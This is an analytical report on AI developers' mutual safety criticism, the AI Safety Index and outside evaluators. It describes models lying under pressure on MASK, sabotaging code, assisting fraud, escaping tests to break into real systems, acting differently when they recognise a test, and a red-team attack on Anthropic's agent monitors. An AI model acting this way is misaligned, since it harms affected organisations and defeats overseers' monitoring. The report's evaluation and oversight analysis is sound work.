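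Ehsan also worries that a tester could use a model's answers to train its own. This explanation is less convincing, at least for tests like those of 2025. OpenAI ran them through an API that any paying customer could use, so a company wouldn't need a safety agreement to copy Claude. The objection matters more if testers get access to unreleased models or to a model's internal workings. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody has said publicly why the deal fell through.

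The idea still has supporters. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called it "the smartest safety idea in months". Microsoft would be in an unusual position under such a scheme, since it has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and makes its own models.

Anthropic has continued testing other developers' models without a joint agreement. In October 2025 it released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to probe how a model behaves, and in January 2026 it followed with a second version and comparisons of newer models. In July 2026 it described cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code or assisted fraud. It also worked with researchers at Thinking Machines on a study of more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to choose between conflicting principles. The scenarios exposed contradictions in the developers' written rules for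 their models.

Anyone can run Petri, so a company that dislikes its results can repeat the test. This partly makes up for the lack of an agreement. But Anthropic still chooses which results to write about, and the other companies don't publish their own reports on the same day.

### Amodei's claim about DeepSeek

Six months before the joint reports, in an interview published on 5 February (Schneider 2025, *ChinaTalk*), Dario Amodei said Anthropic had tested whether DeepSeek's models would give out information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" (Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek*). Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was ‘the worst’* adds that Anthropic routinely runs such evaluations on various models.

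Amodei gave no questions, scores or number of attempts, and did not name the models he was comparing DeepSeek's with. He had a good reason to withhold the questions, because a list of questions about bioweapons, with notes on which answers were correct, would itself be dangerous. But Anthropic could have published the refusal rates without helping anybody build a weapon. It could have said, for example, that DeepSeek's model answered 40 questions out of 40 and that the next worst model answered 31.

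Outsiders could test his claim that the model had no safeguards, because DeepSeek had let anyone download R1, its best-known model, and could not take it back. But only Anthropic had the results for the other models, so outsiders couldn't test his claim that this one was the worst it had seen.

Outside tests support the general point that R1's safeguards were weak. A few days before the interview, researchers at Cisco, which makes networking and security products, reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts in an automated jailbreak test. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, reported that a later version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested for comparison. A US agency isn't a neutral judge of a Chinese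 company, but the gap is very large.

Amodei's claim of "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" remains unconfirmed. Both tests used jailbreaks, so they can't show that a plain request would have been enough. Barak, who also works for a competitor of DeepSeek's, wrote in July 2025 that R1 at least sometimes needs a jailbreak. Amodei may still have been right about his own bioweapons questions, since a model can refuse some topics and not others.

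The comparison with other models looks less dramatic too. In Cisco's test, Meta's Llama 3.1 failed 96 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 86 per cent. That summer, Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with some outside safeguards off and found that they gave detailed help with bioweapons. Those tests used different questions in a different setting, so they don't contradict Amodei. But they suggest that the problem was common across the industry, with DeepSeek near the worse end, and that listeners in February could easily have thought only DeepSeek had it.

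Amodei also had something to gain. R1 competed with Claude, and in the same interview he discussed how the United States should tighten controls on chip exports to China. Chinese commentators noticed this. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translates one who warned against using AI safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony" and another who accused him of double standards. Neither passage addresses whether R1 gave out the information. DeepSeek could have answered the charge much better by publishing its own results on such questions, or by asking Anthropic to show its results to someone both companies trusted.

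### What makes a competitor's test credible

A shared protocol would help most. The companies should agree on the questions, settings and scoring before anyone sees a result, because any choice made later will look like an excuse. If both companies then run the same test on both sets of models, readers can also estimate how much each tester favours its own side. Let *t* be the true lead of company A's model over company B's, and *h* the advantage a model gets when its own developer runs the test. A will measure a lead of *t* + *h*, and B will measure *t* − *h*. If A reports that its model is 10 points ahead and B reports that A's model is 4 points behind, then *t* is 3 points and *h* is 7.

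This assumes that both companies have the same home advantage, which will never be exactly true, but even a rough estimate would be better than what readers had in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could not have made this calculation because they ran different tests. OpenAI wrote that more standardisation would make future rounds easier, and that government evaluators could help with this. The standards body that the two companies are planning with Google could write a protocol. The companies hope to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

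The company under test should also have a right of reply. It knows its model best and is the most likely to notice a wrong setting or a faulty grader. It should see the results early enough to check them, and readers should see its objections next to the findings. But it shouldn't be able to block publication or rewrite the conclusions, and both companies should say publicly that it can't. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic saw each other's results but didn't publish the terms.

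Testers should publish their prompts along with the full answers, including those that the rival's model handled well. In the landlord example, nobody could have discovered from Claude's score that the grader was marking down a sensible answer, but anyone who reads the exchange can see it. Testers could instead give dangerous prompts to a government institute that can repeat the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical solution that Google DeepMind is trying, which is to run private benchmarks in cryptographically secure environments. If this works, a company might be able to prove a result like Amodei's without showing its questions to a competitor.

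Finally, the tester should also run the test on its own current models and publish the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their own models in 2025, which is how readers learned that o3 had done better than Opus 4. Amodei presumably had scores for Claude when he criticised DeepSeek, but he didn't give them. If he had said that Claude refused nearly every question, his criticism would have been stronger. If Claude had also answered some of them, listeners deciding which company to trust would have wanted to know.

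## Checking whether criticism changed anyone's conduct

A well-run test of a competitor's model informs the public, but it makes nobody safer unless the competitor acts on the result. The same goes for a critical post on X. Several companies changed their practices after a rival criticised them, but some would probably have changed anyway.

Criticism counts as the cause of a change only if the target changed afterwards, and in the way the critic demanded. Nothing else should explain the change better, and the change should have lasted. Ruling out other explanations is the hardest part, because a company can face a new law, a scandal and an overdue promise in the same month.

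### xAI's framework and model cards

In July 2025 Barak and Marks criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card. xAI produced one dated 20 August, six weeks after the model came out, along with its first finished safety framework.

xAI's framework (2025) covers malicious use, such as helping someone make a weapon, and loss of control over a model. It sets one numerical limit for each. To be fit for release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lie less than half the time on a test called MASK.

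MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it tells the tourist yes but answers no when testers ask the same question without the role. Grok 4 lied on 43 per cent of the questions, which was within the limit that xAI published on the same day as the score.

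In the card, xAI also said it had added a rule against helping with serious crimes to Grok 4's standing instructions and had introduced filters for questions about biological and chemical weapons. It admitted that earlier versions of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity", which is close to what Barak had alleged about Grok 4.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, from AI Lab Watch, argues that the framework does very little to reduce risk. AI Lab Watch is a project of Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks labs' safety practices and has no competing model to sell. His main objection is that MASK tests whether a model lies when pressured to, which has little to do with whether it secretly pursues its own goals. A model that did so might behave honestly in tests to get released. He also thinks a limit of one half is far too high, especially since evasive answers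 don't count as lies. Grok 2, an older model, lied 63 per cent of the time and was honest only 14 per cent of the time.

xAI had also claimed that its security could stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. A week later, Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code. As Stein-Perlman points out, an outside thief could recruit an insider, so a company that can't stop its own engineers probably can't stop outsiders either.

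He also tested the safeguards. About a week after xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1 per cent of harmful questions, the model still complied with a plain request about making sarin, a nerve agent. It refused the request by the time he published on AI Lab Watch. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* adds that xAI never said whether Grok 4 had met the 1-in-20 limit.

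So xAI did roughly what its critics had asked, though not very well, but it is much less clear that they caused it. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) had promised an updated version "within three months", so the update was already about two months late when Barak and Marks wrote. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August, and xAI had just agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. The Future of Life Institute, which is not a rival, had also asked xAI to publish evaluations and strengthen its framework in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card on AI companies published that July.

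xAI's later revisions follow the legal calendar closely. It updated the framework on 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. In that version, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with the California law and kept both numerical limits. The next version took effect on 30 June 2026, shortly before the EU could start enforcing its own rules, and uses the vocabulary of the EU code. In it, xAI (2026) treats hacking and manipulation as separate risks and makes acceptable risk a condition of release. But its passages on weapons, loss of control and risk acceptance no longer give either number.

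The critics may still have made xAI act sooner, since five weeks is quick for a company that had missed its own deadline. The evidence is thin, but the most likely explanation seems to be that xAI already owed the public a framework and that a bad month made the delay more embarrassing.

The practice of publishing cards has lasted better than the numerical limits. xAI has since published several more, with a shorter wait after launch. Axios reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July. Corrections have also become more open. In August 2025, Stein-Perlman noticed that xAI had deleted a passage about tests by the UK's AI Security Institute from the Grok 4 card without announcing it or changing the card's date. A year later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) listed corrections, including several to safety results.

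But publishing results doesn't make a model safer. Grok 4 carried out 14 per cent of the malicious tasks in the AgentHarm test, and attackers hijacked it in 2 per cent of attempts in the AgentDojo test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports 30 and 33 per cent on the same tests. xAI may have run them differently, but without the model cards nobody outside the company would know to ask whether it had.

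In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI also writes that it never reserves uses of its model as "uncompetitive", which looks like a criticism of Anthropic's ban on using Claude Fable 5 to build competing AI.

### Three rounds of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It says in its two-page summary that the Index exists to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The Index is therefore a useful test of whether public criticism works when the critic has no model to sell.

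For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered public documents, press reports, test results and companies' answers to a questionnaire, up to 3 June. They sorted it all under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. They judged companies against an absolute standard and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. Grades convert to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six area scores.

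| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

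Small differences in the table mean very little. If five experts grade an area and one of them raises a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score rises by 1/(5 × 6), or about 0.03. OpenAI's score fell by that much between December and July, when its overall grade went from C+ to C. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

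xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is too large to explain this way. Even with its December score it would have slipped to fifth, because Meta improved, but it also lost 0.52 points. The institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and the reviewers criticised xAI over Grok's sexualised images of minors. Those belong to the area called current harms, though, where xAI already had an F in December. It lost more in governance and in information sharing, and this time it didn't answer the questionnaire.

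The grades do reflect the August 2025 documents. xAI's mark for risk assessment rose from F in July 2025 to D in December, when the Future of Life Institute credited it with sharing more about its tests. By July 2026 the mark had fallen to D-, and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described xAI's risk thresholds as "effectively non-binding", because crossing one was not tied to any decision about release.

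Another way to measure the effect of criticism is to check whether companies did what the institute asked. In July 2025 it asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, which tell employees how to report dangers and what protection they have. A year later only Anthropic had done so, and California's new whistleblower law may be part of the reason. The institute also asked every company for a first concrete plan to control the very advanced AI the company hoped to build. In July 2026 the reviewers still found no credible plan, even at the three highest-scoring companies.

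OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy earlier, after journalists revealed that it contained very restrictive terms against criticising the company. This is a better example of criticism working, because OpenAI responded to the exposure of a particular document, and a leaked clause is harder for a company to wait out than a low grade.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the Index was "already having an impact in internal discussions". His evidence was that more than half the companies had answered the questionnaire. But five of nine did so in July 2026, against five of eight in December, so participation had stopped growing. Answering the questionnaire also doesn't show that a company has changed how it tests its models.

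The institute isn't a neutral judge. Axios points out that it has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral objected that the Index penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safeguards. That objection is fair for some indicators, but a company that offers downloadable models can still publish a safety framework, and Mistral hadn't published one.

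DeepSeek hadn't either, more than a year after Amodei attacked its safeguards. Nor had Z.ai, which had promised one at the Seoul summit. Accusations and promises were evidently not enough to make these companies act. EU law hadn't been enough to make Mistral, which is based in France, act by June 2026 either, although enforcement had yet to begin.

### Rules that loosen when a rival is careless

The July 2026 Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in the Future of Life Institute's announcement that companies now planned to release systems even if doing so was "demonstrably unsafe".

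OpenAI had allowed for this in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release would increase the danger to everyone and reduce how much harm OpenAI's own safeguards could prevent. For example, a refusal from ChatGPT doesn't protect many people if anyone can get help with a bioweapon from a competitor's chatbot.

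OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These are sensible limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The last condition may also be easy to meet, since the other developer could be the most careless in the industry.

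Under the clause, criticism of a rival could also be used to justify relaxing OpenAI's own rules. Three months after OpenAI adopted the clause, Barak described a powerful model that gave dangerous advice with hardly any safeguards. Nothing suggests that he wanted OpenAI to relax its rules, but a company looking for a reason to do so would need an accusation much like his.

Anthropic's policy loosened in stages. The 2023 version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protection at each level, and in it Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having fully defined ASL-4, the newsletter Obsolete reported. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did set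 out which capabilities would require ASL-4. But the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised.

The larger change came in February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had previously committed to pausing if it couldn't make a model safe enough. One of the Index's reviewers described the new position as a "consideration" of a pause, contingent on competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The new policy did provide for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so it wasn't weaker in every respect.

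Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but any company can make the same argument. If each developer's restraint depends on everyone else's, a single holdout can give all of them a reason to abandon it. Obsolete quotes a senior safety researcher at a leading lab who predicted in early 2024 that voluntary policies would work only until companies got close to human-level AI, and that competition would then take over. The reviewers' finding two years later fits that prediction well.

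### Pauses and promises in 2026

After the test escapes of summer 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Unlike most people who criticise rival companies, the signatories asked for limits on their own employers too.

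OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses, according to Nolan. She quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story".

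The incidents themselves are a better explanation. A company whose agents have just broken into other organisations' systems has good reason to stop and fix its security whether or not its employees write a letter. The signatories had also asked for a mechanism covering the whole industry, but instead two companies paused on their own terms. Some of the repairs started before the first disclosure. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months earlier.

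Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called the pauses a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" for every leading developer, instead of each company choosing for itself when to slow down. Serious preventive controls still seemed to him to be missing.

Amodei's September essay had a more direct effect on a rival. In it, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, regardless of what other companies did. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Huamani and Chan report that he also said the company needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. This comes close to meeting the test for an effect, because within days OpenAI promised what Amodei had asked for, and his essay is the obvious reason, but OpenAI still has to keep that promise.

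InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese account titled after a commenter's wish that Google would crush both companies, reports that Amodei made two promises in a second essay on 30 November. Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to get its safety measures ready. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to prevent a loop in which each new model immediately starts improving the next, faster than people can check the results.

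Amodei wants governments to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic has adopted for itself is between a sixth and a quarter as long. During that wait, Anthropic can still use a new model for safety work once it has confirmed that the model is safe.

OpenAI replied within hours. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the industry limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and raise the limit only as safety research advances. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each new capability threshold. These are principles for the whole industry, whereas Anthropic's delay and waiting period already apply to Anthropic.

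Much of the reply's content was older, although its speed makes it look like a reaction to Amodei. On 22 November Pachocki had suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the piece of text that comes next, its log perplexity over *N* pieces is −(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*, and a lower figure means better predictions. By OpenAI's measurements, log perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. Companies could agree not to go below a certain figure until their monitoring had reached an agreed standard. Such a promise would be easier to check than a promise to be careful, although a model's ability to predict text is only a rough guide to what it can do.

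Influence also ran the other way. In a footnote, Anthropic noted that OpenAI had started assessing the risks of internal training and deployment that summer. Acknowledging this was slightly against Anthropic's interest, and it suggests that the two companies were watching each other.

### The sceptics' reading

Many of the commenters InfoQ quotes saw the exchange as theatre. One predicted that the companies would hold back public releases while their internal research continued as before. That doesn't quite fit the second essay, in which Anthropic said it was delaying training. But outsiders can't check the delay, because Anthropic hasn't published when it would otherwise have started. Anthropic had also held back some frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough yet, so it may have needed part of the six weeks anyway.

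Amodei had written that the rules he wanted would fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. But David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a sample bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress covered any model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, when the frontier was around 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Sacks also said that the bill counted later training, so a start-up that adapted a free model above the bill's threshold could face the same duties as Anthropic.

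Anyone can check Sacks's description of the bill against its text. If he is right, Amodei's account of whom the rules would affect is misleading, and Anthropic should raise the threshold. The training delay could still be genuine, since a company can slow its own work for good reasons and also lobby for a law that suits it.

Nolan's description seems fairer than either side's. She writes that the two companies appear to be competing to show which is more attuned to safety, without slowing down so much that customers leave for a more capable model. Such competition can produce real precautions, but it will favour those that are visible and don't hurt business too much.

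### Whether disclosure works better than accusation

The cases differ in how quickly the rival responded and in what else might explain the response:

| What happened first | What the rival did | How soon | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei attacked DeepSeek's safeguards | Had published no framework by June 2026 | No response | None needed |
| Barak and Marks attacked xAI over Grok 4 | Published a card and a framework | Five weeks | An overdue promise, EU law, a scandal |
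| OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack | Anthropic searched its own test records | Two days | Customers and officials might soon have asked |
| Amodei promised access for evaluators | Altman promised the same | Days | Political pressure after the incidents |
| Amodei announced a training delay | OpenAI proposed limits for the industry | Hours | OpenAI had already published similar ideas |

Anthropic's search, which it said it started because of OpenAI's disclosure, is the best evidence of one company affecting another's conduct. OpenAI hadn't accused Anthropic of anything. If OpenAI had claimed that July that Anthropic's models were probably escaping too, Anthropic could have called the claim a smear, and it would have believed its own denial then.

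An accused company has to admit a fault before it can do what the critic wants. Competitors can respond to a disclosure without admitting fault, but each then has a question to answer about itself, which customers will soon be asking too. A rival can match a public commitment and take some of the credit. Altman could call Amodei's plan a great idea without admitting that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

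Five cases can't establish a rule, though. In the three that favour disclosure and commitment, OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to each other. They compete for the same safety researchers, which makes each unusually sensitive to what the other does. All three cases also came after a run of serious incidents, while governments were paying attention. xAI and DeepSeek might have ignored a disclosure as easily as an accusation.

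### Do companies pull each other's standards up or down?

Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a precaution and competitors feel they have to match it. The opposing theory is a race to the bottom, in which each company drops precautions because the others have. Both theories assume that companies copy each other, so both races can happen in the same industry. The outcome depends on whether companies copy improvements as readily as retreats.

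Suppose a rival matches a fifth of any improvement in a company's standards but three fifths of any retreat (these numbers are invented). The company raises its standards by 10 points one year, so the rival raises its own by 2. The next year the company drops back by 10, and the rival drops by 6. The company's standards are back where they started, but the rival's are 4 points lower. Under these assumptions, an ambitious promise that a company later abandons does more harm than no promise. The reviewer who blamed Anthropic for undermining everyone's frameworks had roughly this in mind.

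There is some evidence that companies with higher safety standards raise those of their competitors. Anthropic published the first policy of its kind in 2023, and other leading labs followed, though governments were also asking for such policies. Between July 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's gap with Anthropic in the Index shrank from 0.54 points to 0.38, and Google DeepMind's from 0.88 to 0.65. Anthropic's score hardly moved, so the gaps shrank mainly because the other two companies' scores rose. xAI's gap grew from 1.41 to 2.01, which suggests that this influence mainly affects companies that already compete on their reputation for safety.

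Companies seem to follow each other both in raising their standards for documentation and in weakening their hardest commitments. A system card takes some staff time, and xAI now publishes one within days of a launch. A promise to stop training could lose a company its place in the market, and all four of the leading American labs in the Index had weakened theirs by mid-2026.

Conditional promises don't necessarily lead to weaker safeguards. If two companies each say "I will pause if you do", they can keep their promises by both pausing or by both continuing. The outcome depends on whether each believes the other will go first, and on whether it could tell if the other cheated. OpenAI's April 2025 clause allows it to weaken its safeguards but doesn't require it to strengthen them when a competitor does. A promise to match a rival's stronger precautions would require that, and Altman's answer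 on evaluators came close to such a promise.

Anthropic's 14-day wait will be a harder test of the race to the top than model cards or access for evaluators, because Anthropic loses research time with every new frontier model and a competitor that doesn't adopt the wait gains two weeks.

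## Judging the outside evaluators now in place

Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait, but somebody based at the company with access to its training records could. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside a developer that tests its models or examines its practices. It usually has no competing model to sell, so the most obvious objection to a rival's criticism doesn't apply. But it may depend on the company it is judging, or see too little of that company to judge it well.

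### Five things to ask about an evaluator

Readers can ask what an evaluator can see, who chose it, who pays it, who can block or edit its report, and whether it applies the same test to every company.

Someone who tests a finished model through an API won't learn that employees noticed warning signs in May. If the company chooses the evaluator, it can pick a lenient one or decline to invite back a harsh one. Paying the evaluator also gives the company influence over it, and giving it free use of expensive models can do the same.

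Letting companies block reports misleads the public even if every published report is accurate. In a made-up example, evaluators carry out 100 reviews, half of them unfavourable, and companies block 40 of the 50 unfavourable ones. The public sees 60 reports, of which 50 (83 per cent) are favourable. Evaluators can help by announcing their reviews in advance, so that readers can notice when a report never appears.

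An evaluator that examines only one company may be able to tell whether that company's precautions are good enough, but not whether they are better than a competitor's. Companies that criticise a rival usually claim that their own precautions are better, and a customer choosing between two chatbots wants to know which company's are.

### Ratings made from public documents

The simplest method is to score what companies publish. The AI Safety Index does this in part, and Stelling and colleagues used only this method when they scored twelve safety frameworks in 2025. They didn't need anyone's permission, and they applied the same 65 criteria to every company. For each of the 780 scores, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that thinks its score is too low can show where they went wrong.

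The detailed scores are more useful than the overall percentages. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet listed. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic got 75 per cent.

The companies had the most room to improve by copying each other in governance. A framework that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have reached 75 per cent, against a median of 20. A framework that did the same for risk analysis would have reached only 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still in development.

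The study mostly measures whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and other researchers might score the same sentence differently. Anthropic's framework scored highest of the twelve, but nobody could have learned from it that Claude would break into real companies during tests.

### Contracted testers and Irregular

Developers also bring in outside organisations to test models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes had tested early and final versions of o3. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended and says the outside teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, the testing covered hacking, deception and planning laboratory work, among other things.

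Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised OpenAI's rules for these testers, reports that OpenAI gives them money or subsidised computing regardless of what they find. OpenAI also reviews their drafts to remove confidential or dangerous details. These rules are reasonable, but OpenAI also told the institute that it reports testers' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", which means many readers get OpenAI's summary of the testers' work.

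Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, built the test environment in Anthropic's incidents and was helping to run the test in Meta's. In both cases the developer was testing its own model, so Irregular was not really acting as an outside judge.

Irregular isn't solely to blame, since Anthropic could have checked for itself whether its models could reach the internet. But the two cases show a risk in sharing contractors. If competing developers rely on the same firm, a mistake in its methods can affect all of them, and their tests are less independent than they look. Irregular and its clients also have a stake in how people explain the incidents, so none of them is the right party to investigate.

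### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither depends on AI developers for income. Both can run the same tests on competing companies' models. The UK institute tested Mythos and GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack on a company, and CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1 with American models.

CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's help to test R1, because anyone can download it. Testing a closed model before release generally requires the developer's cooperation. If the results appear only in the developer's system card, the developer can later remove them, as xAI did when it deleted a passage about the UK institute's tests from the Grok 4 card.

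Government testers also answer to politicians. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. A government may want its own country's companies to look good, or may be in a dispute with one of them. That doesn't show that CAISI has ever distorted a result, but when a finding fits government policy, the method behind it deserves a closer look.

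### The case for working inside the company

An embedded assessor is an evaluator whose staff work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems, employees and documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger can depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo hopes to do this kind of work, so it isn't a neutral source, but it is right about the Hugging Face attack.

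Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for on-site assessors in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Most of them work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. On-site assessors can study sensitive systems without the company sending copies elsewhere, and can ask the person who built a system about a surprising result. If something goes wrong, they already know the company and have agreed terms of access, so an investigation can start sooner.

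The paper also covers the drawbacks for companies. Assessors may see trade secrets or discover misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits, and they take up employees' time. Companies can vet assessors, limit what they take away and make them wait before joining a competitor. The worry about secrets is realistic, because an evaluator that works with several labs is an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, one involving a stolen key to public models, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

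Charnock and colleagues recommend giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar risk work. If the company refuses a request, it should explain why. Assessment should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from the report, but not findings it merely dislikes. The assessors should tell readers when a redaction affects their conclusions. Serious concerns should go to the board or another oversight body, and the company should publish its plans for responding. No current arrangement meets all of these recommendations.

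### METR at Anthropic

METR had worked inside Anthropic before. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, but it was narrow. Claude's January break-in had already happened, but someone testing the monitors presumably had no reason to look for it in old evaluation runs.

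METR has also published unfavourable verdicts. In February Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would lead to a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

The present arrangement began on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR employees company equipment, workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026, in Japanese). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can no longer veto publication, as it could under the older terms that applied to Jurkovic and colleagues.

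Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard for independence under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on the financial part of this standard. Donations provide most of its funding, and it has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies and can't do this kind of assessment without their permission, which is arguably a form of operational dependence.

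Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. It is in early talks with Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models, so its evaluations would share one weakness of criticism from rivals. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, makes the fair point that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

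METR published two reports under the new arrangement on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below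 two and said it had plausibly exceeded two overall. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

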